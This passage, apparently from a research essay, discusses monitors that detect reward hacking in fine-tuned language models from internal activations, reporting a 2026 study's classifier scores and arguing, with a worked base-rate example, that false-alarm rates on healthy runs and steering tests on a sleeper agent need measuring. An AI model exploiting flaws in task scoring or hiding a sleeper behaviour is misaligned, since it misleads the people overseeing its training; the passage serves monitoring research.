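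Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested a different kind of monitor. They trained a classifier on dictionary features to distinguish a model fine-tuned only on examples of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) from one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, then applied it to models trained on mixtures of the two. With 5% reward-hacking data, its F1 score against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers was between 0.76 and 0.91 in three model families. The score was 1 for the ordinary models, but the classifier had been trained partly on activations from those models. These scores are for individual responses, so they don't show how often a healthy training run would look faulty.

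Even a modest false-alarm rate could make most alarms false, because most runs probably don't have any particular fault. Suppose 20 of 1,000 fine-tuning runs have the fault and the alarm goes off for all of them. If it also goes off for 5% of the healthy runs, it will produce 49 false alarms, and only 29% of all alarms will be correct.

Measuring the false-alarm rate for fine-tuning would take fairly little compute, since many runs are short. Researchers could fine-tune one model on about 60 varied but harmless datasets and count how often the alarm goes off. They should count alarms both before and after steering, because steering distinguished the sleeper agent from its control. For a fault nobody has anticipated, though, they would first have to decide which behaviour to look for when they steer.
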